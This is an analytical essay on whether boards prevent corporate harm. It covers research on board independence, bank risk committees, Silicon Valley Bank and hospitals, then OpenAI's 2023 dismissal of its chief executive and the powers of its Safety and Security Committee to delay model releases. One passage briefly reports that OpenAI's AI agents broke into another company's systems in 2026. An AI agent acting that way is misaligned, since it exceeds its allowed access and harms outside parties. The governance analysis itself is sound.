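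Comparing the safety records of companies with different boards is not enough to show whether boards prevent harm, because companies choose their own boards and often change them after trouble. Boeing set up its safety committee after two crashes, so a simple comparison made in 2020 would have linked safety committees with terrible safety records. Such comparisons can also make boards look more effective than they are. If a cautious founder appoints a demanding board and also runs careful factories, the board will get credit for the founder's caution. The most useful studies therefore examine board changes that companies did not choose, usually ones required by a new law.

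### Why a stricter board may know less

Reformers who want boards to prevent harm usually ask for more independent directors. The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain how this could backfire in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), a mathematical model of what a chief executive chooses to tell the board.

In the model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, which means that it may overrule his choice of project. He knows more about the options than the directors do. He wants good advice, but he also values being in control. The argument runs as follows:

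1. If he shares what he knows, the directors give better advice and the company does better.
2. The same information helps them see when his favourite project is a bad one, so they are more likely to overrule him.
3. More independent directors monitor harder, so sharing information with them costs him more control.
4. If the board is independent enough, he does better by keeping quiet. The directors then give poor advice and have little basis for overruling him.

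A much simplified version with invented numbers makes the last step clearer. Suppose good advice is worth 10 to the chief executive and being overruled costs him 40. He shares his information if

10 > chance of being overruled × 40,

which is to say if the chance is below 25%. A board that would overrule him 20% of the time hears everything and blocks a fifth of his plans. A tougher board that would overrule him 30% of the time hears nothing, and may end up blocking none of them. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

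How far this applies to safety depends mainly on whether the chief executive controls what information directors get. If a rule had sent Blue Bell's listeria results straight to its board, Paul Kruse could not have withheld them out of fear of the directors' reaction. Germany's 2021 reform similarly weakens the chief executive's control by letting audit committee members question department heads. Neither measure removes that control, because managers can still decide which tests to run.

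The model is also about value for shareholders. A friendly board may hear about a danger to outsiders and do nothing, because the directors like the chief executive or because stopping the project would cost too much. A tougher board may therefore learn less, while a friendlier one may be less willing to act. Fixed reporting rules look like the best solution, because they let directors be tough without relying on anyone's goodwill for information.

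### Companies that had to add outside directors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds such as WorldCom's, required listed US companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees. The stock exchanges then required independent directors to hold a majority of board seats. Many companies already complied, but others had to change their boards.

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference to estimate how outside directors affect a company's performance. It found that performance improved when outsiders joined the board of a company that was easy for them to learn about, and got worse when the company was hard to learn about.

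Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) describe their method in an early version of their study, which they labelled a rough draft. The effect sizes in it may have changed before publication. The sample covered 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. In 2000, 36% of them did not meet the requirements that would soon take effect. The researchers used this non-compliance to isolate the changes to each board that the rules had forced, and then related those changes to performance.

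They measured how hard a company was for outsiders to understand by looking at stock analysts, who try to predict companies' earnings from the outside. They counted a company as hard to understand if few analysts followed it, or if the analysts' forecasts were far off or disagreed widely. At these companies, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors was associated with a return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the company owns) that was 2.2 percentage points lower. At companies that were easy to understand, the same increase was associated with a return 1.6 points higher. The gains and losses canceled out when averaged over all companies, which could explain why earlier researchers had found so little effect.

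The result fits the model of withheld information but does not confirm it. Outside directors may do badly at an opaque company because the chief executive keeps things from them, or because the business is complicated and they have only a few days a year to learn it. Better reporting rules would help in the first case, while in the second the directors might need more time or expertise.

Another reason to doubt the comparison is that the companies the rules forced to change had chosen their earlier boards, as Kay and Vojtech (2015) point out in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*. These companies probably had characteristics that led them to that choice, and an insider-dominated board might have suited them unusually well. If so, the comparison shows what happens when such companies have to add outsiders, and the effect may be different at other companies.

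The rules may also have changed how directors spend their time. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* raises the possibility that independent directors have fewer opportunities to question managers when they spend more time on committees made up only of outsiders. A safety committee could have the same problem if the people who run the factories rarely attend its meetings.

The study measured profits, which is its main weakness as evidence about preventing harm. Analysts who predict a company's earnings accurately may know nothing about its gas sensors. Still, directors from other industries probably find technical hazards hard to learn about, as Pike River's did, so safety seems closer to the cases in which adding outsiders does not help by itself.

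### Stronger risk management at banks

Banks offer better evidence on the oversight of danger, because they publish a lot of data and their main danger shows up in numbers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups that held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They went through the banks' filings from 1994 to 2009 and gave each bank a yearly score for the strength of its risk management. The score combines six facts:

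- whether the bank has a chief risk officer, the executive in charge of watching risk across the whole company;
- whether that person is an executive officer;
- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives;
- how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's;
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking and finance;
- whether the committee meets more often than the average for all the banks.

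They compared the score with what they call tail risk, the average loss on a bank's stock over its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the banks. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had tail risk about 5% lower the following year, which would reduce a 4.7% loss to about 4.4%. When they followed the same bank over time, to remove the effect of permanent differences between banks, the reduction was about 13%, which would bring the loss down to about 4.1%.

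Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis. They had fewer bad loans and higher profits, and tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. The researchers warn against relying on the size of these crisis effects. They also found no firm evidence that high-scoring banks did better because they owned fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. The difference in holdings was no longer statistically significant once they controlled more fully for bank size.

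It is hard to tell whether risk managers restrained anyone. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that a bank could become more cautious for some other reason, then both cut its risks and promote its chief risk officer. Their additional tests suggest that this does not explain the whole result, but they say the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

They also found that the banks with the heaviest losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management the most afterwards. In the following decade, these banks had weaker risk management than others. The researchers read this as a sign that each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which shapes both its investments and how much it listens to people who worry about them. On this reading, companies don't reliably strengthen their oversight after trouble, and a bank that ignores its risk managers might go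 on ignoring them even if a law gave them better titles.

Only two of the six facts concern the board. The other four are about whether there is a chief risk officer, and that officer's rank and pay. So even if the whole effect is real, directors may be responsible for only a small part of it. They may help most by appointing a powerful chief risk officer and then protecting that person from the chief executive. Some other research is consistent with this. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found better share returns in 2007 and 2008 at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board, whereas having a risk committee made no difference.

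### Risk committees required by law

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with assets of at least $10 billion to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. The committee had to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert in it.

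The law created something close to an experiment, because some banks already had these arrangements in 2010 and others introduced them only because they had to. Balasubramanyan and her co-authors compared how risk changed in the two groups, leaving out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance. Dodd-Frank also brought in stress tests and limits on trading, but these don't distort the comparison if they affected both groups equally. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it.

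The researchers found no sign that the committees or the chief risk officers made banks safer. Their own summary of a later version of the study, with data up to 2018, is CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), which reports 120 variations on the analysis. Risk showed a statistically significant fall in 3% of them, a significant rise in 14% and no significant change in 83%. The measures of risk included swings in the share price, losses on the worst days and the proportion of bad loans.

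The working paper also shows why the comparison group matters. Risk at these banks fell markedly after the law was passed, including at those that already had a committee. A regulator who looked only at the banks that had added one might have credited the committee for the drop.

Banks did write more about risk. The average annual filing used the word 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues. They suggest that some banks may have treated the new requirements as a nuisance, or appointed people who were not good enough to catch serious problems. It is also possible that some banks cut their risks while others took more because they felt safer with a committee watching, so the changes roughly canceled out. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

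This study comes closer than the others to testing whether a required committee works, and its result is discouraging. It found no effect, but that does not prove there is none, especially with only 94 banks in the working paper. The researchers could check whether a committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but had no objective way to judge whether its members understood risk. The study also covers only banks that had no committee until the law required one, and these may be the banks least likely to take a committee seriously.

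The two bank studies are compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk management was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether particular posts and committees existed. A powerful risk officer may reduce risk even if merely having a risk committee does not. *Risk governance*, a study of how large US banks responded to stricter regulatory standards, also found that banks whose boards adopted explicit practices for deciding how much risk to accept had better performance and lower tail risk. The things that seem to matter are much harder to require by law than a committee is.

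### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a legally required risk committee when it failed on 10 March 2023. The bank held more than $200 billion in assets, well above the $50 billion threshold for requiring a committee, which Congress had raised from $10 billion. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

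The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of the failure that April. It concluded that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held managers accountable for managing those risks. According to the review, managers' updates to the board did not properly highlight problems with liquidity (the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back) until November 2022, about four months before the collapse. The Federal Reserve had some interest in blaming the directors, though it also criticised its own supervisors.

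The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly. This mattered more than an ordinary vacancy because, under Dodd-Frank, the chief risk officer reports directly to the risk committee as well as to the chief executive, and provides the reports the committee needs. Without one, the directors depended more on managers who had reasons to present the figures favourably.

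Appointing a chief risk officer sooner might not have saved the bank. Its own tests had shown on and off since 2017, when it still had one, that it was too exposed to rising interest rates. In April 2022 managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank, which made the exposure look smaller without reducing the risk. Directors who understood the calculation could have asked why the measured exposure had fallen when the bank had not sold any bonds. The board lacked information in 2022, but it may also have lacked understanding, and it had failed to act on warnings for several years before that.

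### Boards that understood the risks

Evidence from US banks suggests that ignorance is not the main problem. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the run-up to the crisis of 2007 and 2008. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. An earlier draft of the paper (2010) found that the link with poor results in the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

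Minton and colleagues think the experts supported greater risk because, as far as anyone could tell beforehand, it was good for shareholders. An expert who understands a risk may be more willing to take it than a cautious amateur would be. They rule out the possibility that their results arose because domineering chief executives picked experts who would approve anything.

Beltratti and Stulz reached a similar conclusion about large banks around the world in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012). They compared share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, which most people would have called better governed, generally did worse. They write that either the usual view of good governance is wrong or these banks had taken risks that the market rewarded until the crisis. They favour the second explanation because the banks with the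 best returns in 2006 suffered the largest losses afterwards.

*The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), the academic article behind that summary, also reports that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were no less risky than other banks before the crisis. In slides about the research, Stulz (2012) reports that these banks were closer to default than the others in 2006. He adds that there is no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take fewer risks.

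This is the strongest challenge in the research to the idea that good boards prevent harm, but it is only a correlation. Banks that already planned to grow quickly in complicated markets may have recruited financial experts for that purpose. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more financially experienced directors had weaker risk management, perhaps because the banks treated the experts as a substitute for a strong risk department. If the experts were a poor substitute, some of the extra risk could have come from the weak risk management rather than from anything the experts did.

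Even so, the pattern is what one would expect from directors who serve shareholders well. A bank's shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, but they can lose no more than they invested, and depositors, taxpayers or other banks may have to cover the rest. The DuPont decision divided gains and losses in the same way. Expertise helps a board understand a danger, but the board can still decide to accept it on other people's behalf. Companies that want experts to protect outsiders probably have to give them that job explicitly, with power and pay suited to it.

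### Hospital boards

Studies of hospitals address harm more directly because researchers can measure how well patients are treated. Thomas Tsai and colleagues (2015, *Health Affairs*) surveyed hospitals in the United States and England about their board and management practices and compared the answers with the quality of care.

A study of hospitals found that those with better management practices gave better care, and that those with more highly rated boards had better management. Where boards paid more attention to the quality of treatment, managers monitored it better. Where boards made better use of data on quality, managers were better at setting targets and running operations. This suggests that a part-time board can realistically affect safety by making sure managers regularly review infections and mistakes, even though directors can't check on patients themselves.

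Good management might instead be what allows boards to pay attention to treatment. Directors of a well-run hospital get clear data and face few financial emergencies, so they have time to discuss treatment, while directors of a badly run hospital may spend every meeting on its debts. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations, and no law required only some of the boards to start paying attention, which would have allowed a comparison with the others.

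The study also concerns organisations whose purpose is good treatment, many of which have no shareholders. Nearly everyone expects a hospital board to ask about infections, but a manufacturer's board that slows production to look for missing bolts has to explain the cost to its investors. The link between board attention and safety could be weaker in such companies, or their directors might need more determination to produce it.

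### What is established and what nobody measured

The studies of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank support the firmest conclusions because only they examine changes that the law required companies to make. Their findings apply to the companies that had to change, and they do not rule out that a committee with real authority would work.

The other studies show only correlations. Some of these links may well be causal, but each has at least one ordinary alternative explanation that the researchers could not rule out.

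The researchers did not count injuries, recalls or pollution in any of the bank or company studies. They also did not see what directors were told, so they could not say which of the five conditions had failed. Nobody counted the dangerous plans that managers dropped because they expected the board to object.

Rare disasters would be hard to study even with perfect records. Suppose researchers followed 100 companies with safety committees and 100 without for ten years, and committees halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The researchers would expect about five disasters in the first group and ten in the second. But if committees had no effect, 15 disasters would still split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. Researchers might therefore be unable to distinguish a halving of the risk from chance.

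Researchers can get around this by counting something more frequent, such as minor injuries or defects. But injury rates could mislead researchers just as they misled the boards of Pike River and BP. A better study would record when the board heard of each serious near miss and how it responded. Companies rarely publish their near misses or their boards' responses. The developers of the most capable AI models are also far too few for this kind of statistical study, so evidence about their boards has to come from individual cases.

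## OpenAI in 2023: a board that dismissed its chief executive

Wirecard's supervisory board kept on two managers who had paid out €100 million without its consent. On 17 November 2023, by contrast, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom they no longer believed. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

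### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to make artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) benefit all of humanity. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors were likely to give, so it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profit. The nonprofit's board kept control of that company. The directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of investors' returns, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

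OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave its directors a legal protection that most boards lack, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to vote them out. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), but had no seat on the board.

Investors could still influence what OpenAI did. In Hao's account, Altman began courting Microsoft in 2018. Several Microsoft executives were willing to invest, but Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, had doubts. OpenAI showed him an AI that played video games and a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, but neither impressed him. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. The closest thing OpenAI had was GPT-2, an early language model, so its researchers decided to train a bigger model on more data, partly to win him over. Microsoft first invested in 2019, putting in $1 billion. Some researchers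 on the team of Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival developer Anthropic, came to think that the deal gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them.

### From 17 to 21 November

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, told Altman he was fired, according to a post by Brockman that Fortune (2023) reported.

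In OpenAI's announcement, the board wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said it expected "a seamless transition". Brockman was to lose his position as chair but stay on as president. He resigned that evening. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were also leaving, including the director of research and the head of a team that evaluated risks from AI.

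Altman flew home to San Francisco, set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile", and spent more than 12 hours a day on the phone. In one tense call, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and he answered that he couldn't change his personality. *OpenAI #16*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, who thinks the dismissal was justified, quotes these details from a New Yorker investigation.

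By Sunday 19 November, investors were trying to get Altman reinstated. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thought it ominous that the investors might overpower the board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert* (2023). Murati was also trying to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video streaming company Twitch.

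Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America recounts. On Monday 20 November, employees circulated a letter threatening to resign and join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who three days earlier had told Altman he was fired, signed too. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

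Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft got a non-voting observer, and the new directors promised an independent review, according to OpenAI's statement.

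### What the directors say they were not told

Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, gave her fullest public account in May 2024 in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright. She gave these examples:

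- Nobody told the board in advance that OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT in November 2022. The directors learned of it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- He gave the board inaccurate information several times about the few formal safety processes the company had, so the directors could not tell how well they worked.
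- After Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, he lied to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board.

Some of these complaints are much more serious than others. ChatGPT ran on a model much like ones that OpenAI already offered to customers, so the company's managers may have seen it as a small release. OpenAI said it put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the directors. The complaint about safety processes is the most serious for a board whose job was to put the mission first, but Toner has given no public details of it. Fortune (2024) asked OpenAI to comment on her account and got no response.

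In a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its early funders, Murati has since testified under oath that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Her testimony warrants some caution because she now runs a competing AI company, but she has not always opposed Altman and worked to bring him back in 2023. If she is right, false information about safety reviews was reaching senior managers as well as directors.

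According to BGR, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that several senior leaders had told the board of "grave concerns" before the dismissal, including a belief that Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying". Murati was among those who had raised problems with his management. Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages for his fellow directors and sent them in a self-deleting format because he was afraid of Altman.

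In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive withholds information from a board willing to overrule him, much as OpenAI's directors said Altman did. Unlike the boards of Blue Bell and Pike River, OpenAI's directors noticed that they couldn't rely on what they heard. But they could have required the safety staff to report to them directly, or hired outside investigators to check Altman's statements before deciding whether to keep him.

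### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that they ruled out worries about product safety, the pace of development, and OpenAI's finances as causes.

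The lawyers also criticised how the directors had dismissed Altman. According to OpenAI's summary, the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. Gerut (2024) reports that the board had not realised that firing him would "destabilize" the company. The lawyers found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). The new board declared its full confidence in Altman, and he became a director again.

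"Did not mandate removal" is an odd test, since very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him. Directors normally need only decide that the company would be better off with someone else, and not being able to trust a chief executive's statements is a fairly good reason to do so. The finding therefore rules out misconduct so bad that the board had to dismiss Altman, but leaves open whether dismissing him was reasonable.

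The distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than it appears in the summary. A part-time board can oversee safety only if it gets accurate reports, and Toner complained that OpenAI's board didn't. If managers mislead a board about which models have passed a safety review, the directors cannot know whether the next release is dangerous. The dismissal was not about safety in the narrower sense, because the directors do not claim to have found a dangerous product and dismissed Altman to stop it.

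Outsiders can't determine whether Altman's statements about safety processes were false, because OpenAI published only a summary of the lawyers' report. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley object that the company did not share the full report even internally. The new board was formed under the deal that brought Altman back and had every reason to want the matter closed. The former directors also have an interest in defending their decision to dismiss him. Readers could have judged his statements for themselves if OpenAI had published the lawyers' evidence with employees' names removed.

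### Staff and money could leave

The board met the first four of the five conditions at least in part. The directors had poor information, but they knew it was poor. They probably understood their subject better than the directors in the older cases, since one was the company's chief scientist and another a specialist in AI policy. They had full legal power, and no court or investor overturned the dismissal.

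The board used that power by the smallest possible majority, with four of the six directors wanting to dismiss Altman. Toner's fourth complaint is therefore more important than it sounds, because the decision might never have passed if Altman had got her off the board. Sutskever changed his mind within three days, which ended the majority.

Obedience failed at OpenAI in a way that it hadn't in any of the older cases. Wirecard's managers broke a rule and used paperwork as cover, whereas most of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, which was legal. A board that appoints a new chief executive can't make employees stay. OpenAI's most valuable assets were its researchers and its models. The researchers could all leave, and Microsoft already had access to much of the technology and supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train and run its models.

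The nine in ten employees who signed the letter may not all have thought the directors were wrong. Even someone who agreed with the board had good reasons to sign. If most colleagues left, anyone who stayed would work for an emptied company and own shares worth very little, and if Altman came back, his supporters would remember who hadn't signed. Each new signature made both outcomes more likely and so gave the next person more reason to sign. Murati is the clearest example, because she had complained to the board about Altman and still signed first. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it.

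The staff's threat to leave also limited what the directors could achieve by letting OpenAI collapse, which would prevent harm only if the staff didn't continue the work elsewhere. If the directors had refused to give in, hundreds of researchers might have gone on building the same kind of models at Microsoft. Microsoft's directors answer to shareholders, so a danger that OpenAI's board might have stopped could have been harder to stop there.

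### Can any board withstand this pressure?

One interpretation is that no design of this kind can last. Training the most capable models costs so much that a developer has to keep raising money, and investors can attach conditions or refuse the next round. Employees receive shares whose value depends on growth, and competitors will hire them immediately. A board that protects the mission at the expense of profit will sooner or later have to either give in to people who can leave with most of what makes the company valuable, or lose them. Directors who have seen this happen may choose not to risk it again. Legal scholars call such a gradual loss of social purpose amoral drift.

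Microsoft's wishes helped shape OpenAI's research years before the crisis, and in 2023 investors did not need a vote to help reverse the board's decision to dismiss Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, attributes his return to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Toner and McCauley seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since they argued in The Economist that OpenAI needed outside regulation.

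The directors arguably prepared badly for the dismissal and explained it even worse. They gave one vague sentence of explanation for dismissing Sam Altman, a popular chief executive, and then offered almost no evidence to employees who feared for their jobs. They chose an interim chief executive who soon began working to undo their decision, and they gave Microsoft no time to plan for a company without Altman. With two months of preparation, the board could have had a committed successor ready, along with a written account of its reasons, assurances from Microsoft and a plan for the employees' share sale. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had shown them several documented falsehoods about safety instead of telling them only that Altman was not candid.

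Warning Microsoft or consulting more managers beforehand would probably have alerted Altman, who by Toner's account was already trying to remove her. The majority against him might also not have lasted through a full inquiry. These risks may explain why the directors hurried, but they don't excuse the directors' silence after the announcement, when they no longer had a secret to protect.

Better preparation might well have kept Altman out for longer, and perhaps for good. But the letter would still have been powerful, because Microsoft could offer everyone a job and employees' wealth depended on the company's success. The directors would have needed to reduce that pressure years earlier, for example by making OpenAI less dependent on one supplier of money and computing power. That would have been expensive, and it might have left OpenAI behind its competitors.

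The case is also an extreme test, because dismissing a founder is about the most disruptive thing a board can do. Postponing a model by three months would hurt employees much less, and few of them would resign over it if the directors explained the danger. So the case is strong evidence that staff and investors can reverse a dismissal, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a board from delaying a release. OpenAI's directors never publicly tried to delay one. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors when OpenAI restructured in 2025, so a future board could still try to dismiss the chief executive or delay a release.

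Asked on The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 whether she would make the same decision again, Toner answered "of course", and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). This is compatible with the lawyers' finding that the directors hadn't foreseen how unstable the company would become, since they could have expected a painful week without expecting nearly all their staff to threaten to leave. She also said that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favours structures that involve more people. OpenAI already had such a structure in 2023, and more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back.

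## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's directors tried to replace the chief executive in 2023 and failed. Since September 2024 a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has had the much less drastic authority to delay a single model's release. In October 2025 two state attorneys general made OpenAI promise to keep the committee and its authority. The committee then had a difficult year. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into another company's systems. OpenAI also released a model that it had judged to have a critical level of hacking ability.

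### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI wanted to remove the cap on its investors' profits and at first also proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It could proceed only if two state officials did not object. One was Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. OpenAI's mission names those people as "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings spent about a year on her review and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. OpenAI changed its plan, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation (PBC).

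The Foundation received about 26% of the PBC, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. A 26% stake would not normally be enough to choose a board, so the Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares. These give its directors the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions that OpenAI accepted in that state. The main ones on safety, which Delaware shares, are:

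- On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money.
- The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees how the whole group develops and deploys models.
- The SSC can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.
- The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety.
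- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director must also stay off the PBC's board.

The first condition goes well beyond the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. Those directors could weigh the cost of DuPont's incinerator against people's health, whereas OpenAI's would have to ignore the cost. But OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security decisions. The launch date of a new model is both a safety and a commercial question, and a director who wants to launch could treat it as a commercial one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the SSC's rights.

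State officials can enforce these conditions, whereas normally only shareholders can sue over a breach of Delaware's duty of oversight. Disputes under the California memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. But an attorney general still depends largely on OpenAI for information, and neither side has published anything about these meetings.

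The weakest part of the arrangement is probably the overlap between the two boards. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whom both boards supervise. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a financial company that is an OpenAI customer. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

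The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. If a cancelled launch took 1% off OpenAI's value, a $130 billion stake would lose $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal roughly a year of its charitable spending. Its directors may have a duty to put safety first, but they also have a charitable reason to want the next model to sell.

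### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its internal policy for judging whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. According to Stokel-Walker, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can step in after that.

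It matters a great deal whether a release needs the committee's approval or the committee can only halt it. If approval is required, managers must bring the committee the evidence and wait. Otherwise, the release goes ahead unless part-time directors notice a problem in time. The California memorandum restates the power to halt a release and also provides for the SSC to have an "effective approval right, consistent with current practice". In September 2024, OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, as Peters reported in The Verge, which gives outsiders some idea of that practice.

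The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and on many other occasions had delayed a model by asking for more data before a final review. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise rather critical of the committee, quotes this testimony from the transcript and calls it encouraging.

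None of the boards in the older cases left comparable evidence of holding back a product. Kolter's account is also evidence against a critic's claim, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) at the time of the restructuring, that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The delays did not set off anything like the staff revolt of 2023, which fits the idea that employees will accept a postponed model much more readily than a dismissed founder.

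But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and nobody has published which models it delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result. Managers may have accepted these delays without complaint because they did the business little harm. A delay of several months, just after a competitor had launched a better model, would be a far harder test of whether managers obey the committee.

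### Whether the power covers training and testing

OpenAI's most serious incident in 2026 happened during model training and testing, before any release decision, so a power to stop releases would not have helped. The SSC's authority extends somewhat beyond stopping releases, but how far is uncertain.

The California memorandum quotes the September 2024 resolution that gave the committee its powers, which include overseeing and reviewing safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development must include training and testing, so the committee can almost certainly demand information about both. The promised approval right covers the PBC's actions on safety and security "as described above", so it should also cover development.

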